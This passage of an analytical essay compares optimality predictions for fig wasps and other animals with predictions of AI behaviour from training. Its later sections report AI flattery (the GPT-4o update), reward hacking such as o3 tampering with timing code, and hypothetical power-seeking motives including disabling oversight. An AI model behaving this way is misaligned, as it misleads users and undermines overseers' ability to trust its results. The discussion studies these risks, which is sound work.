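Suppose half of all hosts turn out to be rich and half poor. A daughter leaves 3 offspring if her host was rich and 1 if it was poor, while a son leaves 2 in either case. A mother who ignores the host's size averages 2 grandchildren per egg. If size always predicts correctly whether a host will be rich, she can put daughters on the rich hosts and sons on the poor ones and average 2.5, a gain of 25 per cent. If size predicts this correctly only 60 per cent of the time, she averages 2.1 with the same rule, a gain of 5 per cent. The effort of judging hosts could easily cancel a gain that small.

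The difference between the wasps is good evidence for this explanation, because biologists had predicted it from the hosts' growth. The difference remained after West and Sheldon allowed for shared ancestry, although that left only six independent comparisons. Reliable information is only part of the explanation. Even among wasps whose hosts stop growing, host size explained only about a fifth of the variation in sex ratio.

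What an animal can know may help explain other results too. Wild *Melittobia* females use their own dispersal as a cue to whether they share a host with relatives, and the cue is usually reliable. A foraging animal can't know in advance how rich the next patch will be, and a bird choosing its clutch can't know how much it will rain in June. If their choices turn out not to have been the best ones, that isn't evidence that selection was weak. A fair prediction has to use only what the animal could know when it acted.

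### Conditions a species meets often

Selection can improve a response only when animals have to make it. A mistake that halves a wasp's success in one fig in a thousand lowers her average success by 0.05 per cent. A mistake that reduces her success by 10 per cent in half of all figs lowers the average by 5 per cent, a hundred times as much.

Allen Herre studied 13 species of fig wasp in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987). Broods with one or two mothers broadly agreed with local mate competition theory, and Herre argued that the wasps came closest to the predicted ratios in the conditions their species met most often. In *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios* (2001), Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West estimated how often each of 15 species had one, two or more mothers in a fig. In the most common situations, the wasps deviated least from the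 optimum and individual females differed least from each other. Closely related species were no more alike in these respects than distant ones, so the pattern is unlikely to come from shared ancestry.

Species also differ in how much they adjust. Pentz (2020), summarising the 2001 study, reports that females of species that usually lay alone change their sex ratio little when others are present. Species whose females often lay both alone and with others change it most between one foundress and two. We would expect this pattern if selection had shaped the response itself, and it is harder to explain as a side effect of crowding.

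Other results fit less well. Wang and colleagues studied five species that differ in their usual number of foundresses, yet females of all five produced similar proportions of sons over a lifetime.

The wasp *Ceratosolen arabicus* pollinates the sycamore fig, which it often shares with a related wasp, *C. galili*, that lays eggs there without pollinating. In *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025) found that *C. arabicus* females lay far too many sons when the two species share a fig. They put one *C. arabicus* female into each fig, either alone or about half an hour after a *C. galili* female. Lone females laid 10 per cent sons, and those sharing a fig laid 25 per cent. The males of the two species don't compete for the same mates, so the *C. arabicus* female's sons still had only each other as rivals,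 and laying more of them brought her no benefit.

A *C. arabicus* female that shared a fig had 39 per cent fewer daughters than she would have had alone. Competition for places to lay accounted for 27 percentage points of this loss, and laying unnecessary sons accounted for the other 12. Part of the shift towards sons happened automatically because females lay sons first. But the females also laid more sons than they did when alone, so they must have been responding to the other wasp's presence.

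This mistake is fairly common and has a long history. The two species meet in about 15 per cent of the figs that *C. arabicus* uses in the Kruger National Park in South Africa, and they have shared the sycamore fig for at least 750 generations. If a female lost 12 per cent in every such meeting, one that avoided the mistake would gain nearly 2 per cent on average, which is a strong advantage in a population of millions.

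Greeff and colleagues think that the wasps can't tell the two species apart while laying, perhaps because parts of their antennae break off as they enter the fig. A wasp that ignored all other females would lay too few sons in figs shared only with its own species, and nearly half of the *C. arabicus* foundresses sampled were in such figs. The final analysis included only 20 figs, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the increase in sons was large and clear.

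Greeff and colleagues also dispute one case that others had used to argue that frequent selection produces greater precision. The species thought to be adjusting its sex ratio turned out to be two species, so the adjustment may be the same kind of mistake. Losing one case doesn't overturn a pattern across 15 species, but the *C. arabicus* result shows that meeting a situation often is not enough to produce precision if the animal has no way of recognising it.

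### Inputs fixed before the test

Biologists who measure a model's inputs before comparing its predictions with behaviour cannot adjust those inputs to improve the fit. This may make predictions fail more often, but better measurements can also remove errors that make a correct theory look wrong.

Molbo, Machado and colleagues (2003), in *Cryptic species of fig-pollinating wasps*, checked the usual method of counting foundresses. They used DNA to identify the mothers in 46 figs that each contained more than one dead female. More than one female had produced offspring in only 10 of these figs, and in 5 of the 10 the mothers belonged to two species that look alike. Only 5 of the 46 figs therefore had several mothers of the same species, the situation the formula describes.

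This causes a large error. Given the heavy inbreeding the researchers measured, the formula predicts about 17 per cent sons from two equal foundresses, whereas lone foundresses averaged 8 per cent. A researcher who found two bodies in a fig with only one actual mother would see about half the expected number of sons and might wrongly attribute the shortfall to the wasps' behaviour. The fit improved significantly when Molbo and colleagues used the true number of mothers. They had determined that number from the wasps' genes, independently of the sex ratio, so the better fit supports the theory. They concluded that sex ratio theory was even more accurate than biologists had thought. Greeff and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because other species often disrupt the ratio.

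Measuring inputs in advance doesn't always make predictions more accurate. One population of funnel-web spiders didn't fight as predicted, even though researchers had estimated its payoffs. Fixing the inputs in advance mainly affects how strong the evidence from a match is. Parker's prediction for dung flies was five minutes too long, but it is better evidence than the close match in *Sclerodermus* wasps, where the number of dominant females was an input biologists could choose.

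Herre, Machado and West raised a related problem in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios*. When a wasp's sex ratio departs from the prediction, the wasp could be imprecise or the model could be inaccurate. Their partial solution was to check whether the model fits best in the situations that wasps encounter most often, since a wrong model has no obvious reason to show that pattern. But researchers may also understand common situations better and have more data on them, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

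### Conditions the lineage never met

When a species meets a situation that is new to it, as the invented bird did in the heated aviary, its behaviour depends on the rule it inherited and on which features of the situation trigger that rule.

An evolutionary trap occurs when the environment changes so that a formerly reliable cue leads animals to a harmful choice. Mayflies, for example, find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt can polarise light in a similar way, so mayflies lay eggs on it, where the eggs cannot survive. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female's wing cases but much larger.

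A biologist who asked only what selection favours would predict that mayflies lay their eggs in water and beetles mate with beetles. Both predictions are correct in the environments where the insects evolved. To predict the insects' mistakes elsewhere, the biologist would have to know that the mayfly responds to polarised light and the beetle to colour and texture. Selection explains why the insects use these cues, which usually led to water or a mate. It did not favour mayflies that could tell water from asphalt, because that ability was no use before there were roads.

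Inherited rules can also work well in new conditions. Females of the fig wasp *Ceratosolen fusciceps* normally lay all their eggs in one fig. Greeff and Kjellberg describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed females from their first figs and let them enter new ones. There the females again laid mostly sons first, as females of another species do when they naturally move to a second fig. This is useful because daughters in the second fig need males there to mate with. But selection can't have favoured this behaviour for that purpose in a species that doesn't change figs, so it must be a by-product of how the females lay in their first fig.

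Published examples of evolutionary traps can't be used to estimate how often animals go wrong in new conditions, because striking mistakes attract attention, while successes, such as a bird nesting safely on a new kind of building, are less likely to be published. The examples do show that animals that do well in familiar conditions may either succeed or fail in new ones.

Avoiding the two kinds of error requires different evidence. To predict how well an animal will perform where selection acted, a biologist needs to know the benefits, the constraints and how often the situation arose. To predict what it will do elsewhere, they need experiments that separate cues which normally occur together, for example by using a surface that polarises light but isn't wet. Such experiments can matter even in a species' usual environment, as *C. arabicus* shows.

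### What seven cases can support

The comparison suggests that predictions do best when the trait has a simple link to fitness, mistakes are common and substantially reduce fitness, and the animal has the information and control it needs. Seven cases are too few to show which of these five conditions matters most. If each is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and most of the seven cases don't fit neatly into one. Foraging alone includes an accurate prediction about travel time and an inaccurate one about when a bird should give up poorer prey.

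The cases also aren't independent. Four of them rely partly or wholly on sex ratios, and two of those four draw most of their evidence from ants, bees and wasps. Biologists tend to model traits they expect to be under strong selection, so the seven cases probably overstate how well the method works in general.

Comparisons within a single theory are stronger evidence, because more of the other conditions stay the same. West and Sheldon's wasps all control sex in the same way but differ in how reliable their information is. Herre and his colleagues compared fig wasps with similar lives that differ in how often they share a fig. These results support two of the proposed conditions, reliable information and frequent experience, but only for sex ratios in a few groups of insects. It is reasonable to think the same conditions explain why predictions about foraging or fighting succeed, but this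 still needs testing. Biologists could test it by rating new traits on each condition before anyone compares the predictions with behaviour, and then checking whether the predictions rated most promising are the most accurate.

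## Whether training an AI system resembles natural selection

Fig wasps produce mostly daughters because females that did so left more descendants. People reason much the same way when they predict that an AI system will flatter its users because flattering answers got higher ratings in training. But natural selection and gradient descent work differently, and some critics think the differences make the comparison useless.

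### From training to disposition

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training strengthens whatever makes a system score well.
2. A system with a certain disposition would score well in training.
3. So the trained system probably has that disposition.

The first premise is roughly true, although training can't reward behaviour the system never tries. The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because other dispositions might score just as well.

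*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system trained to find its way through mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so a system that heads for doors gets the same score as one that heads for red things, and the engineers can't tell from the score which one they have. The two behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. The invented bird in the heated aviary raised the same problem, since its ancestors would have stored the same fat whether they responded to short days or to cold.

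Training narrows the possibilities. Suppose a system could end up with any of 1,000 dispositions, all equally likely beforehand, and only ten of them score well. Training then raises the probability of each of the ten from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. Someone who had thought of only one of the ten might take a good score as proof that the system has it, though it probably doesn't. In practice the dispositions won't be equally likely beforehand, and a score that all ten share doesn't change their relative odds.

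*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could help a model pass safety tests without changing the motives those tests were meant to detect. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem.

### Three motives with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this reasoning to a system that writes computer programs. Its reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a rating from another model. Some of the tests are wrong, so the system can get the highest reward only if its code passes those too. At least three kinds of motive would lead it to write such code. "Motive" here summarises what the system's choices tend to bring about, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

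| Motive | Why the system scores well in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It aims for a high score | Keep doing whatever would score well if training were still going on |
| Seeking later power | A high score helps it get released, which serves some long-term goal | Try to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
| A patchwork of narrower aims | Each aim, such as passing tests, tends to raise the score | Anything from its usual work to something dangerous, depending on the aims |

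Developers can try to tell a system that seeks reward from one that seeks later power by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks later power has a reason to refuse, since accepting might stop the developers from releasing it. A harmless system would also refuse.

We need more than the score to judge which motive is most likely, and the same essay lists several considerations. Seeking power would serve many long-term goals, so there may be more ways for training to produce it. A patchwork requires less reasoning before each action, which favours it if training rewards speed. But a patchwork copes badly with unfamiliar tasks, so varied training may favour a more general aim. These considerations conflict, and nobody has measured how much each one matters, so the model is more useful for listing possible motives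 than for choosing between them. A person who already expects one of the motives can emphasise whatever supports it, just as a biologist could always assume a survival cost that made the observed clutch the best one.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* doesn't assume that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. It notes that many current models probably didn't learn some kinds of reward hacking that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them during training. Motives might also change after training if systems reflect on their own aims or share a memory that influences what they do.

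### When learning follows the replicator equation

Some simple kinds of learning do follow the same mathematics as natural selection. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation describes how the share of each strategy in a population changes:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, *u*ᵢ is its payoff and *ū* is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads if it does better than average, and the further above average it is, the faster it spreads. To apply the equation to a single learner, we can let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the learner chooses action *i*.

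Suppose a system can solve programming tasks properly, for an average score of 0.5, or take a shortcut by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests, for an average of 0.9. If it takes the shortcut 10 per cent of the time, its overall average is 0.54. According to the equation, the probability of the shortcut then grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.54) = 0.036.

In a simple rule called Cross learning, the learner raises the probability of the action it has just taken by the product of a small step size, the action's score and the gap between that probability and 1. It lowers the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. With a step size of 0.01, taking the shortcut raises its probability by 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, and a proper solution lowers the shortcut's probability by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The learner takes the shortcut one time in ten and solves the task properly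 nine times in ten, so the shortcut's probability rises by 0.00036 on average, which is the replicator equation's 0.036 multiplied by the step size.

Each step depends on chance, but chance matters less as the steps get smaller. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that under certain conditions a learning model from 1950s psychology follows the replicator equation in the limit of small steps. When those conditions don't hold, a second effect, probability matching, also influences the result. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the corresponding result for Cross learning in two-player games.

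### Why large networks depart from it

These proofs concern learners that store a separate probability for each action. A large network instead calculates its probabilities from shared weights. Engineers usually train it with a policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that raises expected reward.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the standard policy gradient differs from the replicator equation even without a network. It multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability one extra time, so rare actions become more common very slowly. If the system in the programming example starts by taking the shortcut 0.01 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the shortcut takes about twice as long to reach 50 per cent under the replicator equation, but more than 90 times as long under the policy gradient. Hennes and colleagues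 proposed a one-line change to the algorithm that removes the extra factor.

A rare but useful mutation can spread quickly through a population, whereas an equally useful behaviour may stay rare in an AI system throughout training. Predicting what the system will do therefore requires knowing what it did before reinforcement learning began, as well as what the reward favours.

Other approximations add to the difference. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that PPO, a widely used algorithm, would follow the replicator equation in continuous time if it had the exact value of each action, but in practice it has to estimate these values.

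Another common method, GRPO, looks more like the equation at first. The system makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. According to the formula in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one attempt in four is correct, that attempt gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

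A replicator with an above-average payoff always becomes more common, but a correct answer doesn't always become more likely under GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the probability of some correct answers barely rises or even falls, and traces this partly to particular words in the incorrect answers. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes an incorrect answer less likely can also make a correct one less likely.

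The overall direction of training is easier to describe. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, several popular algorithms, including GRPO, increase the probability of a correct answer or some quantity that rises with it. But a "correct" answer is any answer the scoring procedure accepts, so if it accepts both the proper solution and the shortcut, this result doesn't predict which one the system will learn.

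### Six differences between the processes

| | Natural selection | Training an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fitness, which biologists have to estimate | A loss or reward that engineers specify |
| Source of variation | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Randomly sampled attempts, followed by calculated changes to the weights |
| Starting point | An existing organism | Random weights before pretraining, and a network that imitates human text before reinforcement learning |
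| Frequency dependence | Common | Mainly when systems train with or against each other |
| What carries over | Genes, and culture in some species | All the weights |
| Repeating and inspecting | Possible in a few short-lived species | Often possible for those with access and enough computing power |

Some of these differences make prediction easier. A biologist has to guess whether energy gained per minute is a good proxy for a foraging bird's fitness, while an engineer can look up the reward used in training. An engineer can also repeat a training run with one thing changed and see whether a disposition disappears.

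Frequency dependence matters less in GRPO than the formula might suggest. If all four attempts at a problem are correct, each score equals the average, so GRPO strengthens none of them. But an attempt's score doesn't depend on the other attempts, so the group affects how fast a behaviour spreads, not which behaviour scores best. In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, the better strategy changes as hawks become more common. Something similar can happen in AI training if systems play against each other, or if developers rewrite their tests whenever a shortcut becomes common.

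The most important difference may be the starting point. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining gives a system human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives, though a system can understand honesty without being honest. Natural selection could not start with a creature that understood fitness.

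### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to show how a system can acquire aims that differ from the objective that shaped it. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive fitness. Most organisms follow inherited rules, but humans also make plans, and few people plan to make their alleles more common. Some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could likewise produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for a network that plans towards an aim of its own. That aim might agree with the training objective only in the situations that training covered. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

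Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the analogy with natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the link between what developers train a system to do and what it ends up wanting will be complicated and hard to predict. For example, a taste for sweetness once led people to energy-rich food, but now leads them to buy sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

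One objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whenever technology has let people get more of what they enjoy without reproducing, they have accepted it. They expect parents would even give up DNA if this gave their children longer, healthier lives. An AI system that cared about kindness only as much as people care about genetic fitness might end up pursuing "a pointless shadow" of kindness.

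Birth control is evidence for their view, but the example of children without DNA is speculative. Some critics answer that humans must be doing quite well by evolution's objective, because there are so many of us. But fitness is relative to competitors, so a large population doesn't show that its members are maximising their own fitness, just as the spread of speed among the dusty zebras didn't show that the herd was better off.

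Human evolution supports the claim that selection for one result can produce a creature that aims for another, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether the human case carries over

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution works on two levels. Genes build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, making about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years if it updates twice per second. What the brain has learned is lost at death, except what it passed on through culture, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Engineers usually train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting the same weights, so they act directly on what it has learned. Pope mainly argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly outpace safety methods, but he applies the same point to motives.

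He also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system in a new environment, because a child who grows up with sweeteners and contraception has been learning about them all along. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like the products of two separate training runs, and a difference between them doesn't show what one trained system will do when its environment changes.

This is a strong objection to treating people as if they had finished training on the savannah, but it doesn't remove all the evidence. The genes that build the brain's reward system have changed little, and they now produce behaviour that serves fitness less well than it used to. Human evolution is therefore still an example of selection shaping something in one environment that works differently in another. But selection shaped a way of learning, and that is what failed to carry over, so the case is a poor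 guide to how a finished network will behave.

Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, though he considers that a very low standard. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that evolution is the better comparison, partly because a neural network has separate periods of training and use, while a person seems to learn all the time. Both similarities are real, so the choice of comparison depends on the prediction. Lifetime learning fits the way training directly adjusts a single system, while evolution fits what happens when training stops.

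Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the two processes differ greatly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the instructions for a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. They suggest that real friendliness evolved partly because it was a simple way for a small genome to make people seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns in a model's weights, so that solution is less necessary.

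If so, evolution gives little reason to expect that AI systems will become kind in the way people did. But the same difference weakens the argument from human failures, because those failures may also depend on having a small genome. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an unfamiliar process makes the outcome harder to predict, and that developers need a particular outcome. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but not for predicting that a system will have any particular bad disposition.

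### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" challenges the inference from "training rewarded this system" to "this system wants reward". According to the summary in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reward "chisels" patterns into a system, each active in certain contexts. In Turner's example, a system rewarded for collecting rubbish might acquire a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish it sees. Reward strengthened this pattern, but the pattern is aimed at rubbish rather than at reward. Similarly, a bird can have a rule for storing fat without any concept of fitness.

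Turner's argument shows that training with reward doesn't automatically produce a system that seeks reward, but it doesn't show that such training can't produce one. A system that faces many different tasks may do better with one general aim than with thousands of separate patterns, especially if it understands how developers will score it. The order of training also matters. If a system is caught cheating early on, it may stop cheating and never discover a subtler method that would have worked. The final reward scheme would then be a poor guide to the system's disposition, and predicting it would require knowing the system's training history.

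### Selective breeding, or no analogy at all

Some critics writing in 2026 prefer to compare training with selective breeding. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce and largely control how they live, much as developers choose the training data and the reward. Dogs became friendlier to humans than wolves are, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should give developers even finer control, since they don't have to wait for a helpful mutation.

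Dog breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because a breeder chooses the objective. But a breeder still selects dogs by their behaviour, so two dogs that behave equally well may differ in ways that show only in a new situation. Those who favour the comparison also acknowledge that a dog that is safe as a pet might not be safe if it were far more intelligent and powerful. Breeding is therefore some evidence that selection can produce the intended behaviour in familiar conditions, which few people dispute.

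Other critics would drop the analogies altogether. They argue that developers now have direct evidence of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence is more useful than a comparison with another process. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the dispute, asks how anyone could use an analogy with evolution to declare the problem intractable from an armchair. She says researchers can explain, for example, why deep networks are easier to train when some connections skip layers. Researchers do understand that aspect of how networks learn efficiently, but it doesn't explain what aims a network will learn.

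Defenders reply that the central argument does not depend on evolution. A low loss shows that a system produces the right outputs in training, but not how it produces them or what it will do elsewhere. Evolution is one illustration of this, and the maze with red doors is another that involves no biology. Defenders can also point out that direct evidence comes from existing systems, while their main concern is systems with abilities and opportunities that no one has yet been able to test.

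## Predictions about AI systems made from their training, and what was found

Researchers have used a system's training to predict its mistakes on simple puzzles, its flattery and its cheating. Most of these predictions gave only the direction of an effect, which was usually right. But training on a narrow task has changed behaviour in ways that surprised most experts.

### Errors expected from next-word prediction

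In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes to expect from a language model trained mostly to predict the next word of Internet text. They compared their method to adaptationist explanation in biology and cited Gould and Lewontin's critique as a warning that it could mislead. Their analysis resembles an optimality model, with success at predicting words as the currency, Internet text as the environment, and the network's architecture as the source of constraints.

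Suppose a model has to decode a message. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first term measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that sentence is in ordinary text. If the network's estimates were perfect, the second term wouldn't matter, because only one sentence fits a message in a simple cipher. Since the estimates are imperfect, wrong sentences keep some probability, and a common one can end up more likely than the right one. GPT-4, for example, decoded a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons". If "chanted" fits the coded letters 20 times as well, but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence, then "changed" ends up five times as likely overall.

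McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected probable inputs to help less than probable answers, because networks can usually handle inputs they haven't seen. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

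| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the easier case | Accuracy in the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters 13 places | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the version is | 42% | 23% |
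| Encode a message by shifting letters 13 places | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The 2023 paper tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and we can't tell from the order of its sections whether the predictions came before the results. The expanded version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), provides a better test because it added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which came out after the first paper. The probability of the answer significantly affected accuracy in all but two comparisons. Gemini scored zero on the cipher however probable the answer was, and Claude 3 showed no clear effect when forming acronyms.

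Models were also better at decoding ciphers that appear more often online. People commonly shift letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, and GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these shifts but fewer than 3 per cent with any other. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, as predicted, but it had a large effect when models had to give the birthdays of public figures. This exception fits the theory, since a model can't work out a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

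The predictions were right about the direction of the effects and the pattern across models, but the theory did not predict exact accuracies. The five models were trained on similar text, so they are not independent cases, just as five related species would not be. McCoy and colleagues also point out that other ways of learning from text should produce the same effects, so the results can't show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

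### Later models

OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason step by step, which made it a harder case. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but returned when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". On acronyms, o1 was almost perfect at both the common and rare versions, but used far more intermediate text for the rare one.

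McCoy and colleagues considered o1's improvement consistent with its training in reasoning, and its remaining errors consistent with its training on text. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could fit almost any result. To make a prediction about o1 that could easily have failed, they would have needed to estimate how strongly each kind of training affects its answers.

Reasoning doesn't affect every model in the same way either. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on complicated sentences that described either plausible or implausible events. On easy questions about very complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 49 percentage points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones, so Claude relied less on how likely the events were. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on the plausible sentences.

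Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of their riddles asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models answered 85 per cent of the 30 real riddles correctly but only 51 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred human participants answered 51 per cent of the real riddles and 81 per cent of the altered ones correctly.

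The more of a riddle a model could recite from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and to get the altered version wrong, which connects the errors to the training text. Riddles online nearly always have a trick, so looking for one is usually a good rule of thumb, but it fails when someone removes the trick. Although the altered riddles were new to the models, the researchers predicted the errors correctly by considering which cue would trigger the rule.

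Extended reasoning might have reduced the errors, but the nine models answered without it. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave the altered riddles the literal answers they needed, while every other model treated them as trick questions in more than a third of cases.

### A constraint in the architecture

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models that accurately copy random strings fail to copy repetitive ones. Someone who considered only the probability of the answer might expect the opposite, since repetition is easy to predict. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third.

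Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found similar failures in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The more repetition a string contained, the less accurately the models copied it. The researchers think that a model finds its place by matching what it has just written to a similar earlier passage, and then copies the character that follows that passage. In a string such as 01010101, many passages look the same.

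The researchers blame the way most current networks represent the position of each word or character. To test this, they trained small networks that arrange text in rows and columns, so that each character of the copy lines up with the original. Single-layer versions perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. By contrast, an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, still made errors after extra training on copying. This is good evidence that the representation of position limits copying, because the researchers changed it directly rather than only inferring its effect from the failures. It also shows why anyone predicting a network's behaviour needs to know what the network can easily learn as well as what its training favours.

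### Flattery

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a system on their approval should make it more agreeable. Researchers had warned about this for years before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

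Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66, if the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer earns more, 0.75 to 0.65.

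According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it well. Those trials were unlikely to reveal a fault that made users rate the model highly. The model's behaviour changed in the direction that critics of such training had predicted, but OpenAI explained the cause only afterwards. Training the same model with and without the new signal would be a better test of the prediction.

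In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured agreement in 106 models by asking about 20 choices with no right answer, such as what to call a cat. Models could reply only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each choice so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

| How the user asks | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
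| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", while many newer ones agreed much less. The effect was +4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and +7 in Claude 3 Haiku but −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Stating a preference, however, increased agreement in 105 of the 106 models, so a developer who tested only "right?" might wrongly conclude that newer models were no longer swayed by users' opinions. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user said "I've settled on" the option.

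Parikh suggests that if developers trained models against flattery with questions like the first kind, the models may have learned to resist the wording alone. Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt make a comparable mistake. But Parikh can't show that such training caused the change, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

Four series of open models provide more direct evidence, because their developers published versions from before and after the later stages of training. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and by 42 points afterwards. Later training strengthened the effect in all four series, which supports the predicted direction.

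Predicting the exact size of the effect would be much harder, because it depends on how researchers measure it. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" to the equivalent statement reduced agreement by 17 points on average, compared with 7 for the wording in the table. Both options were also reasonable, so agreement was not necessarily flattery. A more serious test would use questions where agreeing with the user means giving a wrong or harmful answer.

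### Cheating on imperfect tests

Long before today's models, researchers also predicted reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. The prediction is that a system will tend to exploit a faulty score if it can find the fault and training rewards it for doing so.

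METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In some attempts, it tampered with the code that measured how fast a program ran. On another, larger set of tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see exactly how METR would score its work on the first set. The results fit the prediction that an imperfect score leads to cheating, but the rate of cheating differed more than fortyfold between the two sets.

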